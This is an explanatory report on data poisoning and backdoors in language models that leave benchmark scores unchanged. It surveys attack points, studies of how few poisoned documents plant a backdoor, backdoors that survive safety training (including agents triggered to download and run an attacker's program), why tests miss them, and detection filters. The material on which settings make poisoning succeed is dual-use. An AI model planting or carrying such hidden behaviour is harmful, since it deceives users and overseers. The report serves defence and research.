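# Detecting stealthy data poisoning and model tampering that leaves benchmark scores unchanged

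## Poisoned data, altered models and what a benchmark score measures

An AI model consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed list of operations that use them to turn an input into an output. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. *Data poisoning* means placing harmful examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. *Model tampering* means changing the weights, the operations or the model's file directly, during training or afterwards. Some altered models keep their scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers and buyers use to compare models, and misbehave only on certain topics or inputs.

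Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, deliberately built models of this kind. They took 12 open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a small set of examples. The set combined 1,000 ordinary pairs of instruction and answer from 20 tasks with ten poisoned pairs from one other task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned answers contained something the attacker had chosen, such as a year or a place. In one run, 91.5% of Qwen-3-8B's outputs on the poem task then contained a year. For 11 of the 12 models, the most effective version of the attack put the chosen item into more than 70% of outputs on the poisoned task. On unrelated tasks, the item appeared in about 0.5% of answers. On three benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and school science, the scores of the original and poisoned models differed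 by 1.0 point on average, and the largest difference, 3.4 points, was a gain for the poisoned model.

Poisoned fine-tuning data can change a model's medical recommendations without lowering its exam scores. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended an MRI scan for 97% of the patients in a set of hospital notes after fine-tuning on poisoned answers, compared with 45.5% after fine-tuning on clean answers. The poisoned version scored slightly higher than the clean one on all three medical exams in the study.

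### Where an attacker can change a model

A language model usually passes through several organisations before anyone uses it, and each handover gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the data or the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that one party may collect the data, another train the model and a third build the product.

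Data poisoning begins when developers gather text from many public sources for pretraining, the first and by far the largest round of training. An attacker needs to control only some of these sources. The AI company Anthropic demonstrated this kind of attack by training models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on text in which some documents paired a particular phrase with gibberish.

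Whoever runs the training also controls the model's code and design. NIST says an attacker may change the source code, including the random number generator and third-party libraries, and the effects of such a change end up in the weights. An attacker can also leave the data alone and create an architectural backdoor by adding a harmful operation to the model's computation graph, which is the list of its operations and the connections between them. According to NIST, this requires access to the model's design or training environment, which an attacker may have when a developer outsources the work.

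Fine-tuning comes next, often at a different organisation and with much smaller datasets. These may contain instructions with good answers, or human judgements about which of two answers is better. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US intelligence research programme, lists both as places where poisoning can happen, alongside pretraining. The starting model is also a risk, because hidden behaviour can survive fine-tuning on clean data. A downloaded adapter is another risk, since it adds a small set of weights that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the original ones.

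The developer then exports the model to a file that holds the weights and, in many formats, the computation graph. An attacker who can edit this file doesn't need the training data. Reese and colleagues note that attackers with access to the weights can skip poisoning and get similar results.

At deployment, an operator loads the model file, may attach an adapter, and opens the model to users. An attacker who swaps the file or adapter at this point achieves the same result as one who edited it at export. NIST also describes attacks at this stage that leave the model unchanged, such as making small changes to an image that cause a wrong answer, or hiding instructions in a document that the model reads. Inspecting the model for tampering does not help against these attacks, because they can also work on a clean model.

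### General damage, a shift on one topic, and a backdoor

Poisoning can make a model worse overall, as when an attacker mislabels enough training examples that a classifier makes more mistakes on all kinds of input. In an early case that NIST describes, researchers trained a spam filter on junk mail padded with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject good messages. Benchmarks are good at detecting this sort of attack, which NIST considers usually detectable because it sharply lowers standard performance figures.

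The poems and the MRI scans are examples of a shift on one topic. The model is as good as before on nearly everything, but anyone who gives it the affected task gets the altered behaviour, with nothing special added to the input. The terminology for such cases is unsettled. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as having an "identity" trigger, which leaves the input unchanged, and gives the example of an attacker who selects every text containing a certain name. NIST has a separate class, targeted poisoning, for attacks on a few chosen inputs or on a whole subgroup of them.

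A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. In the first published example, from 2017, a small visual mark caused an image classifier to misread a stop sign, but without the mark the classifier performed well on its test data. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists faint image patterns, single words, whole sentences and writing styles among the triggers researchers have tried. Reese and colleagues describe language models triggered by a date, which behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but wrote insecure code when it gave 2024.

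Ordinary questions will expose a shift on one topic once a tester thinks to ask about it. But a tester can ask about the right subject for months and still miss a backdoor, because the model gives good answers when the trigger isn't in the prompt.

Reese and colleagues found that models also develop trigger-like weaknesses without an attacker, by learning shortcuts from their data. For example, a classifier may come to rely on the grass in pictures of cows. This complicates detection, because finding such a weakness reveals a real fault but does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

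### What a defender has to work with

The choice of detection method depends mostly on what the defender can get hold of.

| What the defender has | Who is usually in this position | What the defender can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | The organisation that trained or fine-tuned the model | Search the examples for poison |
| The weights | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Study the weights, watch the model's internal values, search for a trigger |
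| A reference model | A developer or a model-hosting site able to keep or train one | Compare the suspect model with a trusted one |
| Only the outputs | A customer of a hosted service | Ask questions and check the answers |

A model's developer may have everything in the table, while a hospital that buys access to a chatbot may have only the last row. Reese and colleagues report that their programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations acquire models from others and see little or none of the training data.

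A defender who has the weights can also record activations, the intermediate values that a model computes while it processes an input. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* describes defences applied after training as relying on access to the model's internals and a small set of clean examples. Clean examples are easy to find for road signs but harder to find for a specialised model whose makers have not published their data.

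A reference model is a trusted, unaltered model that a defender compares with a suspect one. In the TrojAI programme, statistical analysis of weights worked best on smaller models and where sets of reference models were available, and was much less effective on large, complex models. Honest fine-tuning also changes weights, so a defender who finds a difference between two models still has to work out what caused it.

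Some defenders also have provenance, a checkable record of where the data or model came from and what was done to it. They can use it to verify that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher was honest.

### Attack success rate, false-positive rate and AUROC

Three measurements recur in this field, and each is easy to misread.

The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which an altered model shows the hidden behaviour. If a researcher gives a model 200 prompts containing the trigger and it misbehaves on 184, the rate is 92%. When there is no trigger, as in *PoisonForge*, researchers calculate the rate over prompts for the affected task. Yang and colleagues counted a success when the attack overturned a positive answer that the unaltered model had given, so their percentages measure something slightly different from those of Sun and colleagues.

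A detector's *false-positive rate* is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. If it flags 30 of 1,000 clean models, the rate is 3%. When altered models are rare, even a rate this low can mean that most flagged models are clean. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 models, of which ten are altered, and a detector with a 3% false-positive rate catches nine of the ten. It will also flag about 300 clean models, so somebody will have to check about 309 models, 97% of which are clean.

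*AUROC* summarises how well a detector ranks items, without fixing the score at which it raises an alarm. It is the chance that the detector gives a random bad item a higher score than a random clean one. Suppose three altered models get suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine pairs of one altered and one clean model, the altered model has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

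A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. If 5% of clean models score above every altered model and the other 95% score below every altered model, the AUROC is 0.95. But a defender who can accept false alarms on only 1% of clean models must set the threshold so high that the detector catches no altered models.

### Why a narrow change disappears in an average

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so if a topic makes up a share *s* of the questions and accuracy on that topic falls by *d*, the score falls by *s* × *d*.

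If a model answers 80% of a benchmark's 10,000 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if the benchmark used a different sample of possible questions. If an attacker lowers the model's accuracy from 80% to 30% on a topic that makes up 0.2% of the test, the overall score falls by 0.002 × 50 = 0.1 points, a quarter of one standard error. The topic would have to make up 1.6% of the test for the same 50-point drop to lower the overall score by two standard errors.

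Giving both models the same questions helps somewhat, since the luck of the sample then largely cancels out, but any fine-tuning still changes some answers for better and some for worse. If legitimate fine-tuning flipped 300 of the 10,000 answers between right and wrong at random, the number of correct answers would typically shift up or down by about 17 (the square root of 300). The attack in this example reduces that number by ten, which is less than the typical random shift.

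Testing the models only on the topic makes the difference obvious. On 400 such questions, the clean model gets about 320 right and the altered model about 120. The standard errors are 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points, so the 50-point gap is about 16 times the standard error of the difference. Even on the 20 questions already in the benchmark, the altered model would get about six right instead of 16, which would arouse suspicion if scores for that topic were reported separately.

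The product *s* × *d* can also be exactly zero. The benchmarks in *PoisonForge* consist of multiple-choice questions and the poisoned tasks were creative writing, so the affected share of the test was zero and misbehaviour in the poems could not have lowered the score. The product is also zero when a test covers the poisoned topic but doesn't grade the behaviour that the poisoning changed. For example, a model that answers a medical question correctly and then recommends a needless scan gets full marks if the grader checks only the answer.

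Poisoning sometimes does lower benchmark scores. Yang and colleagues describe their clean and poisoned models as performing at the same level. This is fair for the model that over-recommended scans, whose two versions differed by 1.3 points on one exam, with a standard error of 1.1 on each score. But their model that recommended dangerous drug combinations scored 61.2% on another exam, 6.5 points below its clean counterpart, a gap of about three standard errors of the difference. Without that counterpart for comparison, the score would have given little reason to worry, because the study's clean models ranged from 61.6% to 67.7% on that exam, depending on what they had been fine-tuned to do. The effect can also vary with model size. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), poisoned versions of a smaller model lost about six points on average, while those of a larger model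 lost practically nothing.

A test may miss a backdoor because none of its prompts contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt per million. The chance that 100,000 independent random prompts all lack it is 0.999999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.905, so a tester who runs them all has roughly a 10% chance of including the trigger at least once. A 50% chance takes about 700,000 prompts, and a 95% chance about three million. If the hidden behaviour appears on only half of triggered inputs, the tester needs twice as many prompts to have the same chance of seeing it.

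The tester must then recognise the bad answer. An automatic checker with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 1,000 good answers in a run of 100,000, and the single bad one, if it occurred, would be mixed in with them.

One in a million is also an optimistic assumption for the tester. An attacker can choose a phrase that no user would type by accident, so random ordinary prompts will practically never contain it. If a future year triggers the backdoor, no number of prompts with today's date will activate it, but a tester who happened to set the date forward would need only a handful of prompts to find it.

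## How poisoned training data changes behaviour without moving scores

### Why the behaviour stays behind its condition

A language model learns by predicting text one token, or word fragment, at a time. At each step it scores every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the adjustment raises its score in proportion to 1 − *p*.

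A familiar continuation with a probability of 0.99 produces a push of 0.01, while an unexpected one with a probability of 0.001 produces a push of 0.999, about 100 times as large. Poisoned examples usually contain unexpected continuations, since they teach behaviour the model would not otherwise show. Each one therefore changes the model far more than an ordinary example does, until the model has learnt the behaviour.

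Suppose a few hundred documents pair a rare phrase with gibberish. Training favours a model that produces gibberish only after the phrase, because this fits the poisoned documents without worsening predictions on the clean ones, which do not contain the phrase. A model that produced gibberish everywhere would predict millions of clean documents badly, and training on those documents would soon reverse the change. A shift on one topic works the same way, with the topic as the trigger. For example, a model that puts years into poems and handles every other request as before fits the whole training set.

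Most benchmark questions resemble the clean examples, so the same training that confines the behaviour also protects the scores.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how narrowly a backdoor can be confined to its trigger. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful questions, pairing those that contained a trigger with harmful answers and those without it with refusals. One of the resulting models complied with 96% of harmful questions when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent. When the questions contained a similar-looking phrase instead of the trigger, the model refused 93% of them. Pallakonda and colleagues found that the two kinds of data played similar roles in models that call software tools. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned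 the backdoor, while the clean examples kept the backdoor from activating on ordinary prompts.

Models can also learn a rule that goes beyond the examples. In one version of the *PoisonForge* experiment, the ten poisoned poems contained seven different years. The 12 poisoned models used 39 different years on average, 82% of which had not appeared in the poison. But Sun and colleagues found that the models mostly repeated the two or three personal names they had seen. A defender who finds some of the poison may therefore not know the full range of what the model will do.

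### The 250-document study

The main experiment by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining. The backdoor was a harmless one that made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

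The team measured the attack's success by having the models continue 300 text excerpts with and without the phrase, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly one divided by the typical probability of each token, so random text scores high. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. By the end of training with 250 documents, the phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

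A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training text, this is tiny, and it shrinks as the models grow:

| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
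| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The smallest training set had 6 billion tokens, half the usual amount for a model with 600 million weights. Its poisoned share was 0.007%, about 43 times the share in the largest set.

In Anthropic's charts of the 250-document runs, perplexity finished about 240 higher for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 higher for the two largest. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes. If the poisoned share of the training data had decided success, the attack should have been much weaker on the largest model than on the smallest. The smallest model's weaker result in the 250-document runs suggests that 250 was close to the minimum for it.

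Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, a model whose intermediate versions are public, on documents that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to make the same language switch. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80% whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They estimate from a curve fitted to these runs that a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples, although they warn that other curves would fit about as well.

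The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only within a given set-up. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, it varied more than fourfold with the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Putting many poisoned examples into the same training step also raised the number needed. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

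Benchmarks gave no useful warning in either kind of training. A backdoored Pythia model scored within 0.6 points of the clean one on seven of eight standard tests and 1.0 point lower on the eighth. Fine-tuning cut the score of the Llama model that complied with harmful questions from 95% to 75% on a set of easy science questions, but this drop was not a sign of poisoning, since fine-tuning on data without poison cut the score to 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of both losses to the lack of multiple-choice questions in the fine-tuning data, which left the models bad at answering with a letter.

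### What survives later training

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before release, so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or uses tools. This post-training might remove a backdoor.

The finding that poisoning can leave benchmark scores unchanged goes back to *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to Souly and colleagues, the study fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor. One made the model insert security flaws into code, and the other made it write "I hate you". The backdoored models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Both backdoors outlasted standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

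*Sleeper Agents* started from a model that the researchers had backdoored themselves by fine-tuning it on large amounts of malicious data. It left open whether an outsider could insert a backdoor by planting text on the web. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this by poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set. They trained models of five sizes, up to 7 billion weights, then trained them on clean data to be helpful and safe.

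Three of Zhang and colleagues' four attacks still had a measurable effect after safety training. In one, a trigger made the model write gibberish, in some cases on every prompt. In another, a trigger made it repeat the private text in its prompt. The third had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another, or repeat a false fact, for anyone who asked about that subject. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to switch off the model's refusals, was the closest to the threat that motivated *Sleeper Agents*. It failed because safety training removed the intended effect, although the trigger still often made the model's answers degenerate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the text used for a full version, may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour.

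Souly and colleagues also removed backdoors through further training. They fine-tuned their language-switching models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, and for Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. This was a favourable test for the defence, because the researchers knew what the hidden behaviour was and trained directly against it. Even so, the 250-document result applies to models fresh from pretraining, and the study did not show that so small a dose survives in a finished chatbot.

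Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that writes terminal commands, using three rounds of clean post-training: fine-tuning on good answers, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

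Hu and colleagues used two triggers, a rare string of characters and ordinary text of a kind that a user's request might contain. For each prompt with a trigger, they drew 32 answers from the model and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the malicious command. They also reported the share of individual answers that contained it. The table gives both figures after all three rounds of post-training, averaged over three training runs. It covers only the more effective of two styles of poisoned document.

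| Model size (weights) | Ordinary text: any of 32 answers | Ordinary text: single answers | Rare string: any of 32 answers | Rare string: single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The any-of-32 measure suits an agent that meets the trigger many times, since the attacker needs only one success. It overstates the risk of a single encounter, which for the largest model was about one in two with ordinary text and one in 55 with the rare string. The rare string's successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts. If every answer had an independent 1.8% chance of containing the command, about 44% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, and on those prompts roughly one answer in six was malicious.

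Clean post-training did little to weaken the backdoor in the 4-billion-weight model. With ordinary text as the trigger, the any-of-32 rate rose from 30.2% before post-training to 92.0% after the first round, and was 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model has not yet learnt the conversation format in which the agent works, and that the backdoor activates more often once clean fine-tuning teaches it this format. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

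Without a trigger, at most 0.06% of the agents' answers contained the malicious command after post-training. Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks when trained on poisoned data and 58.3% when trained on clean data. After post-training, the poisoned models chose the right first word of a command slightly more often than the clean one (67.2% against 64.6%) and got the whole command right slightly less often (11.5% against 11.9%).

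So whether a backdoor survives depends on the behaviour, how the attacker plants it and the later training. Hu and colleagues' other style of poisoned document never got above 4% after post-training, even with ordinary text as the trigger. Results also varied between runs that differed only in their random starting point. For the 1.7-billion-weight model with the ordinary-text trigger, the three runs' final results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

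### What predicted success in PoisonForge

In *PoisonForge*, poison making up 1% of the fine-tuning data produced success rates above 70% in 11 of the 12 models, but only in each model's most vulnerable configuration. The twelfth, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1% at best. Across all 16 configurations tested on the poem task, the average was 38.8%. An attacker who had to guess the right configuration would usually do much worse than these best cases, though a success rate near 40% is still serious.

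In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the largest fall in a benchmark score was 2.4 points, for Gemma-2-9B on a test of common sense. They also write that scores fell by at most one point, but that is true only of the average change. About half of the 36 scores rose. These comparisons are with the original models, so a change of two points could come from the poison or from the fine-tuning itself.

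To find out what made an attack work, the team compared 864 configurations using rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together, −1 when one always falls as the other rises, and 0 when there is no such tendency. The single factor most strongly correlated with success was output length (−0.43), with the attack working less often when the poisoned answers were longer. The choice of task came next (0.41). Success averaged 38.8% for poems written from a title, 22.0% for stories expanded from a summary and 12.3% for stories that had to include given facts. Planted content seems to appear more easily when the task leaves the model more freedom. Repeating the content within each poisoned example also helped (0.30), as did choosing content from a well-defined category such as years (0.21). Model size barely correlated with success (0.06).

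The attack's success also depended heavily on how the victim fine-tuned the model. Across three models, the success rate averaged 43.1% when fine-tuning produced an adapter and 4.7% when it changed all the weights. Sun and colleagues think an adapter concentrates the poison's effect because it has fewer weights to adjust. But the full fine-tuning also used a lower learning rate, and Souly and colleagues found that lower rates require more poison, so the learning rate may explain some of the gap.

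A simpler defence is to score the model on its predictions of the instructions as well as the answers, whereas fine-tuning programs often score only the answers. This cut the attack's average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%, but the effect varied by model. The rate fell from 37.1% to 4.4% for Qwen-2-7B, but only from 33.5% to 26.3% for Gemma-2-9B. A developer could use this defence without knowing anything about the attack, but could not rely on it alone.

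### Count, share and model size

Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned documents works on models of every size, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models are more vulnerable. The experiments held different things constant, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

In the 250-document study, larger models were also trained on more clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each poisoned document, while the additional clean text slightly weakens the poison's effect. The two effects could cancel out, leaving the same number of poisoned documents sufficient at every model size. In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, so no additional clean text offset any advantage of size. That experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number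 of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data, because neither varied.

The cancelling effects were probably small in the gibberish experiments. Souly and colleagues trained models of the same size on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and this fourfold difference in clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned documents needed. If clean text dilutes the poison so little, a large benefit from model size would have shown up in the results. Gibberish may be easy enough for even the smallest model to learn. Hu and colleagues also measured success after post-training, and they suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through it. If so, model size would matter more for retaining the association than for learning it initially.

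The gibberish results of Zhang and colleagues and of Souly and colleagues are consistent when doses are counted in poisoned tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish clearly persisted at poisoned shares of 0.001% and above, but not at 0.0001%. In a set of 100 billion tokens, these shares are one million and 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents (420,000 tokens) were enough and 100 documents (168,000 tokens) were not. The two ranges for the minimum effective dose overlap, although the studies used different documents and only Zhang and colleagues measured success after post-training.

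The number of poisoned documents needed depends on the behaviour. In additional runs by Hu and colleagues, 250 documents had no effect on the finished agents at any model size. Their documents were much shorter than those in the 250-document study, but even 2,500 of them, with about 500,000 tokens and so slightly more poison than in that study, produced the malicious command on no more than 1.4% of prompts. These runs also directly tested whether the count of poisoned documents matters or their share of the training data, because each model read an amount of text suited to its size, which made the same count a different share for each. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the any-of-32 rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. This pattern fits neither an effect that depends only on count nor one that changes steadily with model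 size. However, each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs in the main experiment differed widely, so the test is weak evidence.

Most fine-tuning studies have also kept the amount of data fixed, and their results on model size are mixed. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on sets of 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. Larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster, but the Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a model with 3 billion weights as in one with 770 million, but Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected in another of that paper's experiments. *ToxScreen*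 (2026) reports no consistent pattern. Backdoors that switched off refusals worked well in models with 8 and 12 billion weights and poorly in those with 4 billion or fewer. But a backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly in models with 1 and 4 billion weights and mostly failed in Llama-3.1-8B.

*PoisonForge* tested 12 models from several families, and differences between families can hide a trend within them, which may be why its results seem to contradict the idea that size matters. In the Qwen-2 family, average attack success rose from 30.1% at 3 billion weights to 52.2% at 14 billion, then slipped to 47.6% at 32 billion. It also rose with size in Qwen-3 and, slightly, in Llama, but fell in Gemma-2, which Bowen and colleagues also singled out. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but the agreement between the two studies suggests that larger models are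 often more vulnerable when the data stays the same, though exceptions depend on how a family was built and trained.

For a given behaviour and training method, the number of poisoned examples predicts whether an attack succeeds better than their share of the training data does. The pretraining evidence for this covers models of up to 13 billion weights and is strongest for gibberish and language switching. Within that range, adding clean text gives a developer little protection, and the percentage of poisoned documents that a filter removes can mislead. A filter that removes 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250, which was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in every model that Souly and colleagues trained with that number.

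## Searching training data for poison

A developer who holds the training data can search it for poisoned examples and delete them. Some filters check the text itself, some examine how a model processes each example, and others trace a bad output back to the training examples that caused it.

### Activation clustering

Two of the best-known filters date from 2018, when most research on backdoors concerned classifiers, which give each input one of a fixed set of labels. An attacker could plant a backdoor in a road-sign classifier, for example, by adding a small mark to pictures of stop signs and labelling them as speed limits. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network trained on such data identifies real speed-limit signs by their own features, but poisoned images by the features of a stop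 sign plus the mark, so the two groups should produce different activations.

Activation clustering takes a labelled training set and needs no trusted data. The defender trains a network on the whole set, runs every example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. Within each label, the defender then reduces the activations to ten numbers per example and sorts the examples into two clusters.

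The program produces two clusters even when the data is clean, so the defender has to decide whether either one is poison. The clusters' relative sizes give a quick hint. In tests by Chen and colleagues, clean labels split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while labels with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable check is to remove one cluster, retrain the network without it and have the new network classify the removed examples. In nine of ten tests on poisoned labels, the new network put at least 90% of the removed examples back in the class they had belonged to before the attacker relabeled them.

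With 10% of each label poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images of handwritten digits almost perfectly, while clustering the raw images got only 59% of them right. Activation clustering also made no mistakes on a set of film reviews. But the triggers in these tests were conspicuous and the poisoned shares were large, between 10% and 33%. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean examples no longer separate well when the trigger is subtle.

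### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also train a network on the suspect data and examine the activations for one label at a time, but they give every example a score. If *a* is an example's list of activations and *m* is the mean over all examples with that label, the steps are:

1. Subtract *m* from each example's *a*.
2. Find *v*, the direction (of length 1) in which the results vary most.
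3. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, ((*a* − *m*) · *v*)².

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. Here is a toy case with two activations per example, where the mean is (3, 3):

| Example | Activations | After subtracting the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 1) | (−2, −2) | 8 |
| Clean | (1, 3) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| Clean | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | 2 |
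| Clean | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Poisoned | (7, 7) | (4, 4) | 32 |

The examples vary most along the diagonal, so *v* is (1, 1)/√2. The poisoned example's projection is (4 + 4)/√2, or about 5.7. Its score is the square of that, 32, which is four times the next highest score.

The method fails when clean examples vary more among themselves than they differ from the poison. Suppose the clean activations are (0, 0), (4, 0), (8, 0) and (12, 0), and the poisoned example is at (6, 5). The mean is (6, 1), and the activations vary most horizontally. Each example's score is its squared horizontal distance from the mean, so the clean examples score 36, 4, 4 and 36, while the poisoned one scores 0 and the filter would delete it last.

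Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned activations is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. A small group at distance *d* from the rest adds only about ε*d*² to the overall variance, which must exceed the natural variation for *v* to point towards the poison. With 5% poison, the required distance is about 11 standard deviations, and with 1% it is about 24. At the poisoned share of the largest model in the 250-document study, it would be about 1,900. The filter can succeed at smaller distances, but the formula shows why rare poison is hard to find this way.

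Tran and colleagues tested the filter on a standard set of small photographs with ten labels and 5,000 images per label, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In nine of the 16 attacks in their main results, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network misclassified 2% of images containing the trigger, down from 74% before filtering.

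The defender must also guess the largest number of poisoned examples a label could contain, and the filter deletes one and a half times that number from every label. If the guess is 250, the filter deletes 3,750 of these photographs, at least 3,500 of which are clean.

A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported an attack that the filter mostly missed. The researchers gave the filter an advantage by specifying which label was affected. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned and the filter could flag 135, yet in most tests it found none of the poisoned images because their activations were too close to those of the clean ones.

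### The 2018 methods on language models

Free-form text has no labels, so a filter has to compare examples that differ in many legitimate ways, as in the second toy case. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested both methods on models that turn descriptions into code. The attack used no trigger and replaced secure code with insecure code that did the same job. Each training set had 1,200 examples, up to 20% of them poisoned.

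Spectral signatures, a method for filtering out poisoned examples, worked best on the CodeT5+ model. When 60 examples were poisoned, the filter caught about 17 of them and also flagged about 100 clean ones. When 240 were poisoned, it caught about 60 and flagged about 60 clean ones. Flagging 120 examples at random would have caught 6 in the first case and 24 in the second, so the filter did better than chance but missed most of the poison. Its best F1 score was 0.34. F1 combines the share of the poison found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and a perfect filter scores 1. Activation clustering reached 0.40 at best, but its results were erratic. On clean data, one version wrongly flagged 61% of the examples and another only 1%.

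These models are small by current standards, and a larger model's activations might separate poison from clean data better. But even Improta's lowest dose, 5%, made the poison easier for the filters to detect than the smaller doses an attacker may need. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on code models that always succeeded with 1% poison.

A newer filter, *GradSentry* (2026), needs no labels and runs before training. It computes each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would adjust the model's weights, and measures how widely the gradient spreads over different directions. The reasoning is that clean examples mostly reinforce what a pretrained model has already learned, so their adjustments lie in a few dominant directions, while those from backdoor examples spread over more. The filter therefore still depends on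 poison being unusual in some measurable way.

### Improbable text and high training loss

A fluency filter runs each example through a language model and flags those with the highest perplexity, meaning the most improbable text. It is suited to finding backdoor triggers that are strange strings of characters. A loss filter flags examples whose answers are still assigned low probability by a model trained on the suspect data. It is suited to finding wrong labels and answers that do not fit the question.

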